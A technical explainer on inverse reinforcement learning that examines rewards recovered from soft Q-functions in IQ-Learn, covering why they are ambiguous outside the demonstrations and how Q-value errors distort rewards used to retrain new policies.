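# Rewards recovered from soft Q-functions: reliability outside the demonstrations and retraining of new policies

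## How is a reward read off a learned soft Q-function?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem matters because people can perform many tasks, such as driving, for which they could not write down a reward. Some methods first fit a soft Q-function, which scores each action by its long-run consequences, and then compute a reward from those scores by subtraction. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind.

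### Soft values and the softmax policy

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. In a state s, an agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The policy's occupancy is the distribution of state-action pairs it visits, discounted in the same way. Demonstrations are triples (s, a, s′), without rewards, sampled from the expert's occupancy.

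An agent that maximises return will typically choose one action per state. This makes it a poor model of a human demonstrator, since a single clumsy move would have probability zero. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning therefore rewards randomness by adding the entropy of the agent's action distribution, the average of −log π(a|s), to the reward at each step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any set of demonstrations then has positive probability, so the model can treat lapses as random mistakes.

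The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward plus entropy after taking action a in state s and acting optimally, in this softened sense, from then on. Given Q at some state, the agent's problem there is to choose action probabilities that maximise average Q plus entropy. Setting the derivative to zero makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) minus a constant. The probabilities must sum to one, which forces the constant to be the log-sum-exp of Q, and that number is also the maximum the agent attains. Three equations follow:

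V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V is the soft value of the state, and the policy in the second line is the softmax policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that for a given reward the third equation has exactly one bounded solution. It also proves that economists' dynamic discrete choice models, in which people maximise utility plus private random shocks, obey the same three equations when the shocks are suitably normalised. Several results about what can be inferred from behaviour come from the literature on those models.

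For example, suppose a state has two actions, left and right, with Q-values of 2 and 1. The soft value is log(e² + e), about 2.31, and the policy goes left with probability exp(2 − 2.31), about 0.73.

### From a nested search to a search over Q

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does well and every other policy does worse. Written as an optimisation over rewards r and policies π, it is

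max over r, min over π: E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy and ψ is a convex penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. The minimisation over π is a whole reinforcement learning problem, and a naive solver has to run it again each time the reward changes. Adversarial methods shorten the inner loop by alternating small updates of a reward model and a policy, much as generative adversarial networks do. Garg and colleagues' complaint about them was that such training is unstable and sensitive to implementation details.

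Their alternative was to search over Q alone. The change of variables rests on the inverse soft Bellman operator, which is the third equation above solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

For a fixed policy π, the value in this formula is V^π(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with the action drawn from π. The reward is then a linear function of Q plus a known term, and the linear function is invertible because γ is below 1. Rewards and Q-functions therefore correspond one-to-one. Garg and colleagues proved the same property for the version that uses the log-sum-exp value. The correspondence does not extend to rewards and behaviour, because many different Q-functions produce the same policy.

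Two further steps remove the inner loop. For a fixed Q, the policy that solves the inner minimisation is the softmax policy, so no search over policies remains. The learner's expected reward plus entropy also collapses, because the successive values along a trajectory cancel, to (1 − γ) times the expected soft value of the starting state. What is left is a maximisation over Q:

max over Q: E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)]

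The concave function φ determines the penalty. Choosing φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) penalises the square of the recovered reward at the expert's state-action pairs, and a smaller α makes the penalty harsher. Garg and colleagues showed that this corresponds to minimising the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy distributions, as measured by a chi-squared divergence. Their simplest proof that the objective is concave needs φ to be non-decreasing, but this φ decreases once the reward passes 2α. They therefore proved that the solution never lies beyond that point.

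The method produced very good policies for its time. Given one demonstration of Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for the adversarial method GAIL.

### Offline and online training

The starting-state term caused overfitting in practice, so Garg and colleagues replaced it. Under the occupancy of any policy, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)]. The term can therefore be estimated from any available transitions, and the two variants of IQ-Learn differ in which transitions they use.

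The offline variant uses only the expert's transitions. The next-state values in the first two parts of the objective then cancel, leaving Q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). So the offline objective becomes

min over Q: −E_expert[log π(a|s)] + (1/4α) E_expert[ ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] )² ]

The first term alone is behavioural cloning, or supervised learning of the expert's actions. Kang likewise interprets the IQ-Learn objective, apart from its penalty, as fitting a softmax policy to the expert's choices. Offline, the dynamics affect the objective only through the next states in the squared penalty.

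In the online variant, the learner also acts in the environment, and training draws half its transitions from the learner's own experience and half from the expert's. A 100-step toy problem shows how this extra experience can help. From the first state, the expert's action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the single demonstration included only one of them. Behavioural cloning learned nothing about the missing state and averaged a score of 54. Online IQ-Learn scored the full 100 in every run because it could discover that one action in the missing state leads back to a state in the demonstration.

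Online training on continuous control tasks differs in a second way, which the derivation above does not cover. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) observed in *LS-IQ* that IQ-Learn's theory penalises the reward only on expert data, whereas its implementation for these tasks penalises it on an even mixture of expert and learner data, which performs significantly better. They showed that the modified objective amounts to a regression that pulls the recovered reward towards a fixed positive number on the expert's samples and a fixed negative number on the learner's (plus and minus one, at a standard setting). The optimal reward is then bounded, which the original penalty does not guarantee. However, the penalty now depends on the policy, so the softmax policy no longer solves the inner problem exactly.

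Two rewards recovered with IQ-Learn can be based on very different data. An offline run constrains the reward only on the expert's transitions, while an online run with the mixed penalty also constrains it on the learner's own transitions during training, including its early mistakes.

### Two forms of the recovered reward

Once training ends, the reward comes in two forms. The state-action form is the inverse soft Bellman operator itself, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], and it needs an average over next states. Computing that average takes either known dynamics or a fitted model of them. The transition form uses the one next state that actually occurred:

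r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γ V(s′)

Averaging the transition form over next states gives the state-action form. The two are identical in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the transition form varies around the state-action form with variance γ² times the variance of V(s′), so two visits to the same state-action pair can yield different rewards. The transition form is much easier to compute, and Garg and colleagues' published algorithm uses it.

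With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an intractable integral, so a separate policy network approximates the softmax policy, and its value V^π replaces V. V^π is never larger than V, and the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from the softmax policy to the network. Because the next state's value is subtracted in the reward, the recovered reward is slightly too high for transitions into states where the network has not kept up with changes in Q.

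Recent papers still use this subtraction. *DO-IQS* (2025) uses it to recover a reward from the same Q-function that gives the policy, for problems where the agent must decide when to stop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on each transition, clips the result and trains a separate reward network to predict it. Garg and colleagues had suggested such an explicit reward model as future work.

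### A log-probability plus a shaping term

The softmax equation says that Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting this into the state-action form gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The recovered reward is therefore the learned policy's log-probability plus a term that depends only on state values. In the earlier example, if left leads to a state with value 1, right leads to a state with value 2, and γ = 0.9, then subtracting the discounted next-state value from the Q-value gives a reward of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for left and 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for right. The decomposition gives the same rewards, with −0.31 + 2.31 − 0.9 = 1.1 for left and −1.31 + 2.31 − 1.8 = −0.8 for right.

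The value terms are an instance of potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here Φ is −V. The intermediate values cancel along an endless trajectory, so the discounted terms V(s) − γV(s′) sum to V(s₀), the value of the starting state, whatever the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against a common overstatement of this result. Individual steps around a loop can carry shaping reward, and it can even be positive on every step, but the discounted sum is the same for every policy, so going round the loop gains nothing overall.

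The 1999 theorem concerns ordinary optimal policies, but the invariance also holds for soft-optimal ones. Gleave and Toyer prove this for all dynamics, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping leaves the log-policy unchanged. Unlike shaping, doubling a reward makes the soft-optimal policy less random, although it does not change which policies are optimal in the ordinary sense. The size of a recovered reward relative to the entropy bonus therefore matters.

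*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. That reward is log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], so the freedom that shaping leaves is the choice of v. Counting unknowns gives the same result, since with n states and k actions a reward has nk entries, of which the policy determines n(k − 1), leaving one free number per state.

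For example, adding 1 to Q for every action in the state reached by going right changes no action probabilities, but it lowers the reward for going right from −0.8 to −1.7 and raises the rewards for acting in that next state to compensate. In IQ-Learn, as Kang shows, only the squared penalty determines which of these alternatives is learned. It favours rewards that are small on the data, whether or not they are the ones the expert was pursuing.

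### Why extract the reward at all

IQ-Learn produces a working policy along with its Q-function, so the reward isn't needed to choose actions. The reward can still help explain behaviour. Kang's examples include health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions to estimate how they trade risk against benefit. A reward can also help predict behaviour under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues trace this use to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a rule fitted to old behaviour forecasts badly after a change in economic policy. A learned policy is such a rule, but the reward, if it is the right one, can be used to work out the new rule. IQ-Learn's rewards may not suit this purpose because they depend on the environment's dynamics, which Garg and colleagues listed as a limitation.

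The third reason is to use the reward for new training, with a different network or learning algorithm, or on a robot that must keep improving after the demonstrations run out. Gleave and Toyer include this use in the aim of the field, which they describe as recovering a reward that leads a reinforcement learner to behave like the demonstrator. Garg and colleagues also presented their rewards as usable for inverse reinforcement learning, citing a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on one simulated robot.

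Retraining tests that aim by computing the recovered reward, holding it fixed, and training a newly initialised policy on it by reinforcement learning. This policy inherits neither the learned Q-function nor the learned policy, so its only information about the task comes from the reward. In IQ-Learn's own training, by contrast, Q and the reward it implies keep changing as the policy changes. The reward model also keeps changing in adversarial training, so it can still be corrected when the policy exploits a flaw in it.

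A new policy starts out acting more or less at random, so its training soon requires rewards outside the demonstration support. In theory, this support is the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with positive probability. It is very wide for a softmax expert, which gives every action some probability in every state it reaches. A finite data set covers far less. For example, an action whose Q-value is 10 below the best one has a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, so a few dozen demonstrations will almost never contain it. In practice, then, the support is the set of pairs in or near the data. The formula Q(s,a) − γV(s′) still returns a number everywhere else, even where no demonstration has constrained the Q-values used to compute it.

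## Which parts of the Q-function do demonstrations determine?

Suppose the Q-function is a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Gradient descent changes an entry only if it appears in the objective, so the terms of the objective show which entries the demonstrations can affect. In a neural network, by contrast, each weight update changes the output at many inputs. The table is still useful because it separates the values based on data from those a network extrapolates.

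### What each term of the objective changes

On a single expert transition (s, a, s′), the offline version of IQ-Learn minimises

−Q(s,a) + V(s) + r²/(4α), with r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

The first two terms equal −log π(a|s), and the third is the penalty. Because V(s) is a log-sum-exp, a small increase in Q(s,b) raises it by π(b|s) times as much. One gradient step therefore makes these changes, all scaled by the step size:

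- Q(s,a), for the expert's action, rises by 1 − π(a|s) − r/(2α).
- Q(s,b), for each other action in the same state, falls by π(b|s).
- Q(s′,b), for each action in the next state, rises by γ r π(b|s′)/(2α).

The demonstrations constrain Q in both directions at the expert's state-action pairs. The log-probability term raises Q(s,a) relative to the values of other actions in the same state, and the penalty lowers it once the reward grows large.

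If the expert always takes the same action in s, the Q-values of the other actions there keep falling for as long as training lasts. Because s is usually also the next state of the preceding transition, the update for that transition raises them again, but the increase is only γr/(2α) times the decrease, where r is the preceding transition's reward. This factor stays below one as long as r is below 2α, which is where Garg and colleagues proved that solutions lie. The fall slows as π(b|s), the probability of an untaken action b, shrinks. With two actions and no penalty, reaching a gap of 8 between the Q-values takes about fifty times as many steps as reaching a gap of 4. The Q-value of an untaken action therefore depends on when training stopped.

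The tabular problem has no finite solution in this case. The loss is the sum of two nonnegative terms, −log π(a|s) and a squared term. Both approach zero as the Q-values of the expert's actions go to 0 and those of all other actions go to minus infinity. In that limit, the recovered reward is zero at every step of the demonstrations and minus infinity for every other action.

Garg and colleagues' formula for the optimal reward also shows that demonstrations alone don't determine the reward for state-action pairs the expert never visits. With α = 1, the reward is 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are the learner's and the expert's occupancies of the pair. If only the learner visits a pair, the reward is minus infinity. If neither visits it, the ratio is 0/0 and the reward is undefined. The reward in the first case also depends on the statistical distance behind the penalty. With the same expert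 data, it is −1 for the squared Hellinger distance and −1/2 for total variation.

Next states enter the loss only through V(s′). This hardly matters in a complete trajectory, because each next state becomes the current state one step later. But Garg and colleagues thinned their demonstrations for the offline experiments, keeping every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every 5th in LunarLander, so most next states never appear as current states. For each of those states, the penalty constrains a single number, V(s′), and no term compares the actions. IQ-Learn still matched the expert on Acrobot from one thinned trajectory, so a network can fill gaps between neighbouring states well enough to choose actions.

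In online training, the loss before the penalty has two parts: −Q(s,a) + γV(s′) on the expert's transitions, and an average of V(s) − γV(s′) over a replay buffer, which stores past transitions, including the learner's own. The replay term lowers V(s) and raises V(s′) in states that the expert may never have reached, but these changes mostly cancel. They would cancel fully in every state except the starting one if the transitions carried the discounted weights that the theory assumes. An evenly sampled buffer leaves a net downward push on V of about 1 − γ per visit, which is 1% of the push from the V(s) term alone when γ is 0.99.

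The replay term also depends on Q-values only through V, so it provides no basis for preferring one action to another. If a Q-table started with equal entries for a state the expert never reached, this term would keep them equal. Something else must therefore explain online IQ-Learn's perfect score on the 100-step toy problem, where the learner had to choose correctly in a state missing from the demonstration. A penalty that also covers the learner's transitions, as in the continuous-control code, would be enough, and a network's generalisation might be too.

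Garg and colleagues averaged the theoretical penalty over the expert's occupancy alone so that it could adapt to any expert, including one who solves the task in several ways. As a result, the reward of a state-action pair the expert never visits can take any value without changing the penalty. Their proof that the problem has a unique solution assumes a strongly convex penalty, but this average is strongly convex only in the rewards of visited pairs.

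The remaining entries receive no gradient. In a table, they keep their initial values. In a network, fitting the other entries changes them too, so their final values depend on the network's architecture, its initialisation and how similar the unseen inputs are to the seen ones.

### A worked example

An agent starts in state S. Going right leads to G, where the episode ends. Going left leads to X, where both actions lead back to X. Every demonstration goes right, so the data never include X. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose training stopped at Q(S,right) = 1 and Q(S,left) = −3. The learned policy then goes right about 98% of the time.

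If G has value 0, the recovered reward for going right is 1. For going left it is −3 − 0.9V(X), which depends on a value that the demonstrations don't constrain. The table gives three possibilities. Its last column assumes that the two actions in X have equal Q-values.

| V(X) | Reward for going left | Reward for each step in X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | −0.69 |
| −10 | +6 | −1.69 |
| +10 | −12 | +0.31 |

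No expert transition starts or ends in X, so the offline objective has the same value in all three rows. Adding any number of demonstrations of going right would not distinguish them. Because the formula subtracts V(X), a lower guess for V(X) produces a higher reward for going there. Starting the Q-values at zero also affects this reward, since V(X) is then log 2, or 0.69, and the reward for going left is −3.62.

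Even the reward for going right depends partly on a convention. The demonstrations stop at G, and the programmer sets V(G) to 0. If V(G) were 2, the reward for going right would be −0.8. Al-Hafez and colleagues list the assumption that end states have zero reward as one source of instability in IQ-Learn.

Bounding the Q-function does not solve the problem. In the total-variation version of IQ-Learn, the theory restricts rewards to between −1/2 and 1/2. Garg and colleagues suggest enforcing this by squashing Q into the range such rewards could produce, ±(1/2 + log k)/(1 − γ) for k actions. In the example, this range is ±11.9, and the Q-values in all three rows fit inside it, even in the rows with rewards of +6 and −12.

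For a softmax expert, the gap is due only to too little data. An expert with these Q-values at S would go left 1.8% of the time, so thirty demonstrations would have a 58% chance of missing X, but a large enough set would include it. More demonstrations from a deterministic expert would not fill the gap, because that expert would never go left at S.

### The ambiguity that full coverage would leave

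Complete data would not determine the reward either. As the shaping results showed, an expert's policy leaves one free number per state even when it is known everywhere. Kang proves that the unpenalised part of IQ-Learn's objective leaves all of these numbers free. Take any bounded function c of the state and add c(s) to the Q-values of every action in s. The soft value V(s) also rises by c(s), and the recovered reward changes by

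c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

The changes at successive steps cancel when averaged over the expert's occupancy, leaving (1 − γ) E_start[c(s₀)]. The starting-state term of the objective changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the sum of the two terms is the same for every choice of c. The penalty selects among these choices, which Kang calls "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification" of the true reward.

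The three rows of the table differ only by this kind of shift at X. They are shaped versions of one reward, so exact retraining on any of them would give the same policy. The level of V(X) would therefore remain ambiguous even if the expert had visited X many times.

Visits to X would still show which of its two actions the expert prefers. The table sets the two equal, but Q-values of 10 and −10 would fit the existing demonstrations just as well. In general, a state with k actions and no data has k − 1 unknown preferences, in addition to the one free number that every state has. If the expert never took an action in a visited state, the data show only that the action's Q-value there is low.

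If the expert visited X, the penalty would also apply to the rewards around X and would then determine the level. Suppose the expert sometimes went left and then chose evenly between the actions in X. With Q(S,left) held at −3, and each squared reward weighted by the expert's discounted visits, the penalty is smallest when V(X) is −2.31. Entering X and every later step then have the same reward, −0.92. This would not show that the expert disliked all those steps equally, because a squared penalty is smallest when a fixed total is spread evenly, whatever the expert wanted.

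In a stochastic environment, the usual implementation squares the transition form of the reward, while the theory squares the state-action form. This adds the variance of the transition form across next states to the penalty. Kang shows this for squared Bellman errors, and the same algebra applies here. The extra term creates a further preference for Q-functions that give similar values to all the states an action might lead to, and more data does not remove it.

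One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This identifies the reward up to a constant only if the dynamics allow no non-constant shaping function to produce a shaping term that is the same for every action, a condition Kang also states. The example fails this condition. The agent collects any reward in S whichever way it goes, so that reward does not affect its choices and cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

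### What an anchor action adds

Economists usually remove the remaining ambiguity with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows or sets to zero. In Kang's example, John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is engine replacement, and the cost of a new engine is treated as known.

Kang sets out why one known reward per state is enough. The differences between log-probabilities in a state equal the differences between Q-values, so the policy gives every Q-value relative to that of the anchor a₀. At the anchor itself, the soft Bellman equation contains no unknown reward and becomes an equation for V alone:

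V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

This equation has exactly one bounded solution because γ is below 1. V then determines the anchor's Q-value, followed by all the other Q-values. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q-value gives the corresponding reward.

In the example, suppose the analyst knows that the first action in X has reward 0. If the expert would choose that action half the time, then V(X) = 0.9V(X) + 0.69, which gives V(X) = 6.93 and a reward for going left of −9.24. If the expert would choose it 90% of the time, V(X) is 1.05 and the reward for going left is −3.95. At 10%, V(X) is 23.0 and the reward is −23.7. An anchor removes the ambiguity that remains under full coverage, but using one here requires the expert's policy in X, which the demonstrations do not contain.

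Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences between actions. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) call the same assumption strong in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. The two descriptions are compatible. No observed behaviour can contradict the anchor, but a wrong anchor yields a shaped version of the true reward, which can make predictions about a changed environment wrong. Economists accept that risk because they want an exact reward for such predictions, such as how customers would respond to a coupon. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have more often settled for a set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations.

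Kang and colleagues base a training method on this argument. It combines the log-likelihood of the expert's choices with a squared Bellman error that applies only at anchor actions. Using the likelihood alone would be imitation learning, which they conclude is a strictly easier problem. They also exclude IQ-Learn from the methods that fit the Bellman equation. IQ-Learn defines its reward to make the equation hold for every Q-function, so the equation cannot rule any out.

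The guarantees for anchored methods hold only where the data provide coverage. The theorem in Kang's lecture note identifies Q and the reward only on the state-action pairs that the expert covers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses a normalisation policy as its anchor and bounds the error of the recovered reward. The bound adds the error of the estimated Q-function to the error of the estimated policy. It multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, and by constants that measure coverage. These constants are finite only if the expert sometimes takes every action that the normalisation policy takes and the data include the states that policy would reach.

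### Which rewards are feasible when some actions are unseen?

Another way to handle ambiguity is to describe all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations and postpone the choice among them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, did this for finite environments with a fixed number of steps. Their expert is deterministic and maximizes expected reward, with no entropy bonus.

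Earlier work called a reward feasible if it made the expert's action optimal in every state. Offline data cannot establish this because they contain no expert actions in states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's policy earns the highest possible return from the start of an episode. They proved that feasibility under this definition does not depend on which actions the reward makes optimal outside the expert's states. A policy that copies the expert wherever the expert goes never reaches the other states, so its behaviour there cannot affect its return.

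Lazzati and colleagues proved that even under this weaker definition, the feasible set cannot be learned from partial data. Whether the expert's action is the best one depends on where the alternatives lead, and even infinitely many demonstrations contain no information about an action that nobody took. However, two bounds on the feasible set can be learned. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible under every dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that are feasible under at least one. They showed that no tighter bounds are learnable. A proposed reward is certainly feasible if it is in the inner set, certainly infeasible if it is outside the outer set, and undecided otherwise.

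The same reasoning applies to the rows of the example, using discounted returns. With V(X) at 0 or +10, the reward for going left is so low that left would be the worse choice wherever it led, so those two rewards are surely feasible. The row with a reward of +6 is undecided because the demonstrations don't show where left leads. Under the true dynamics, going left earns 6 and then −1.69 at every step in X, for a discounted total of about −9.2, well below the 1 for going right. But if left led to G, it would earn 6, and the expert would have been wrong to go right.

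Lazzati and colleagues proved a general version of this and called it a bitter lesson. When the only data come from a deterministic expert, every surely feasible reward gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's. The two actions would differ only in their immediate rewards, so the expert's reward would have to be at least as high.

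This severe restriction rules out, for example, a reward under which a driver accepts a penalty for braking now to avoid a collision later, unless the data also show what happens without braking. Lazzati and colleagues concluded that the restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning and its limitations.

The remedy in their theory is a second data set, collected by a more exploratory policy. It needs no expert actions beyond those already known. If the dynamics of an alternative action are known and differ from those of the expert's action, some surely feasible reward function gives the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action. In the example, records of going left and of both actions in X would make the +6 row surely feasible. One of their algorithms, PIRLO, allows for sampling error by checking each reward against all the dynamics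 plausible given the data. They propose it as a check on rewards from other methods, and tried it with hand-written rewards on highway driving data.

A surely feasible reward always exists, because assigning 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to everything else gives one. In the states that the expert visits, tabular offline IQ-Learn moves towards a reward of this shape, but with minus infinity in place of −1. In states that the expert does not visit, such as X, the simple rule assigns −1 to every action, whereas IQ-Learn's objective leaves the reward undetermined.

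*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect demonstrators and adds an explicit rule for state-action pairs that none of them visited. The rule requires the value of each such action, meaning its reward plus the value of what follows, to be at least a margin δ below the value of the state. The analyst chooses δ, and nothing in the demonstrations could show that choice to be wrong.

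## How do errors in the Q-function become errors in the reward and mislead a fresh policy?

A recovered reward is the difference between two numbers that are often far larger than the reward itself, so a small percentage error in either can swamp it. Let ΔQ and ΔV be the errors of the learned soft Q-function and soft value, measured against those of the true reward. The true values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Subtracting that equation from the formula for the recovered reward gives the reward's error:

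Δr(s,a) = ΔQ(s,a) − γ E[ΔV(s′)]

In the worst case, the two terms have opposite signs and their sizes add up:

|Δr(s,a)| ≤ |ΔQ(s,a)| + γ E[ |ΔV(s′)| ]

Kang proves that the error in a state's soft value is at most the largest Q error among that state's actions. So if every Q-value is within ε of its true value, every recovered reward is within (1 + γ)ε of the true reward.

The bound is weak because ε is usually large compared with the reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Leaving entropy aside, its Q-values are near 100, so an error of 1% in Q, which would be a good fit in most regression problems, is as large as the reward. If the value of the next state is also off by 1% in the opposite direction, a true reward of 1 can be recovered as low as −0.99 or as high as 2.99.

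The ratio of Q to reward is 1/(1 − γ) in this example, so it rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The ratio is smaller when the episode is about to end, or when positive and negative rewards offset each other. With 20 steps left and γ = 0.99, Q is about 18, and a 1% error in Q distorts the reward by 0.18.

The same expression appears in work on the Bellman error, the amount by which a learned value function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation for a known reward. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied this error in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* when estimating the value of a fixed policy. A reward read off from a Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation by definition, so any Bellman error the Q-function had under the true reward becomes error in the recovered reward.

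Fujimoto and colleagues showed that Q errors of the same size can produce very different Bellman errors. If every Q-value is too high by 1, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is only 0.01, because the errors on the two sides of the equation nearly cancel. If each Q-value is off by 1 in a random direction, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. A recovered reward is therefore accurate where successive states share an error. Networks tend to make similar errors on similar inputs, and successive states often resemble each other, so the worst case is probably uncommon within the data.

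Their experiments also showed that more accurate value functions can have larger Bellman errors. With a million transitions from the policy under study, minimising the Bellman error directly produced the lowest Bellman errors. Yet the resulting value functions were further from the true values than those from fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly regresses Q onto targets computed from an older copy of itself. Rewards recovered from the more accurate value functions would have been worse. Success at predicting returns or choosing actions is therefore weak evidence that a Q-function will yield a good reward.

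### Extrapolation beyond the data

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning were the first to encounter the largest of these errors. Their methods learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions and rewards, without trying new actions. The usual training target for Q(s,a) is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and the action with the highest Q-value may be one that nobody took in s′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation selects the most optimistic error and repeated updates carry it back to earlier states. The book traces the problem to work before the deep learning era and names BCQ, BEAR and CQL as the methods from 2019 and 2020 that made it central. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning later called the analogous problem in learned rewards "reward extrapolation error".

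*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines extrapolation error as the gap between the Q-function that is correct for the recorded data and the one that is correct for the real environment. Reweighting the recorded transitions cannot close this gap, because it cannot add state-action pairs that are missing from the data.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains why the error is so often an overestimate. Many Q-networks use rectified linear units, and such networks become linear outside the range of their training data. If Q is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising beyond them. The paper tested this on four data sets of simulated robot tasks. It trained the Q-networks only on actions in the data, so no maximisation could have inflated their values, and then searched for the action with the highest Q-value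 in each state.

On data from Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible magnitude, while the highest-scoring actions averaged 95%. On the other three data sets, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and the highest-scoring ones 98% to 99%. Layer normalisation, a common way to keep a network's outputs bounded, changed these figures by at most one percentage point. Extreme actions are sometimes the right ones, so the magnitudes alone do not prove that the values were wrong. Better evidence comes from an algorithm that lowers Q-values outside the data range, which matched or beat earlier methods on the same family of benchmarks.

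Researchers in offline reinforcement learning still disagree about how much these errors matter. *SMAC* (2026) describes value estimation errors as the main problem offline methods try to overcome, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the largest errors to unfamiliar actions, where the network's estimates are least certain. But in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that, across eight environments, the method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. They also found that performance often depended on how well the policy handled states missing from the training data.

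Park and colleagues' finding gives little reassurance about retraining. Every method they compared for turning values into a policy kept the policy close to the recorded actions so that it would not exploit errors in the values. A fresh policy normally has no such constraint, and it starts in the unfamiliar states where they saw policies fail.

IQ-Learn has some built-in protection against overestimating the Q-values of unrecorded actions. Garg and colleagues noted that its offline objective has the same form as CQL's objective with all rewards set to zero, and CQL is designed to hold those values down. But the IQ-Learn objective lowers them only in states that appear in the data.

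### One overestimated action raises the value of a state

Kang shows that the log-sum-exp of k Q-values lies between the largest of them and the largest plus log k. Garg and colleagues multiplied the entropy bonus by 0.01 in their offline and simulated-robot experiments, which reduces the maximum gap from log k to 0.01 log k. The soft value V of a state is then almost exactly the Q-value of its highest-scoring action, so an error in that Q-value carries over almost unchanged to V.

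Suppose a state has two actions with true Q-values of 100 and 95, and the network estimates the poorer one at 105. V rises from about 100 to about 105. With γ = 0.99, the recovered reward for taking the poorer action is 10 too high, while the reward for every transition into the state is 4.95 too low. If the network had estimated the poorer action at 85, V would have fallen by less than 0.01.

Because of this asymmetry, Q errors that average zero still raise V on average. If two actions have equal value and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, V is on average 0.22 too high with a full entropy bonus and about 0.5 too high with the bonus scaled by 0.01. Random errors therefore lower the average reward for entering unfamiliar states. This mild deterrent gives little protection, because the overestimated actions inside those states still carry rewards that are far too high.

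Training corrects such an error quickly in states from the demonstrations, because the offline update lowers the Q-values of untaken actions most when those actions have a high probability. This quick correction does not happen in other states.

### Averaging over next states

The reward formula also needs the expected value of the next state, and each way of estimating it adds its own error. The transition form uses only the value of the state that followed. If an action leads with equal probability to states worth 90 and 110, a true reward of 1 appears as 10.9 on some visits and −8.9 on others, even when every Q-value is exact. These estimates average to the true reward, but each is off by about ten times its size.

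Fitting a model of the dynamics removes the noise but introduces a bias. According to *DO-IQS*, using estimated transition probabilities changes the Bellman error by γ times the sum, over next states, of the error in each probability multiplied by the state's value. With γ = 0.99, if the model wrongly moves 1% of the probability from a state with value 100 to one with value 0, the recovered reward changes by 0.99, again about as much as the reward itself.

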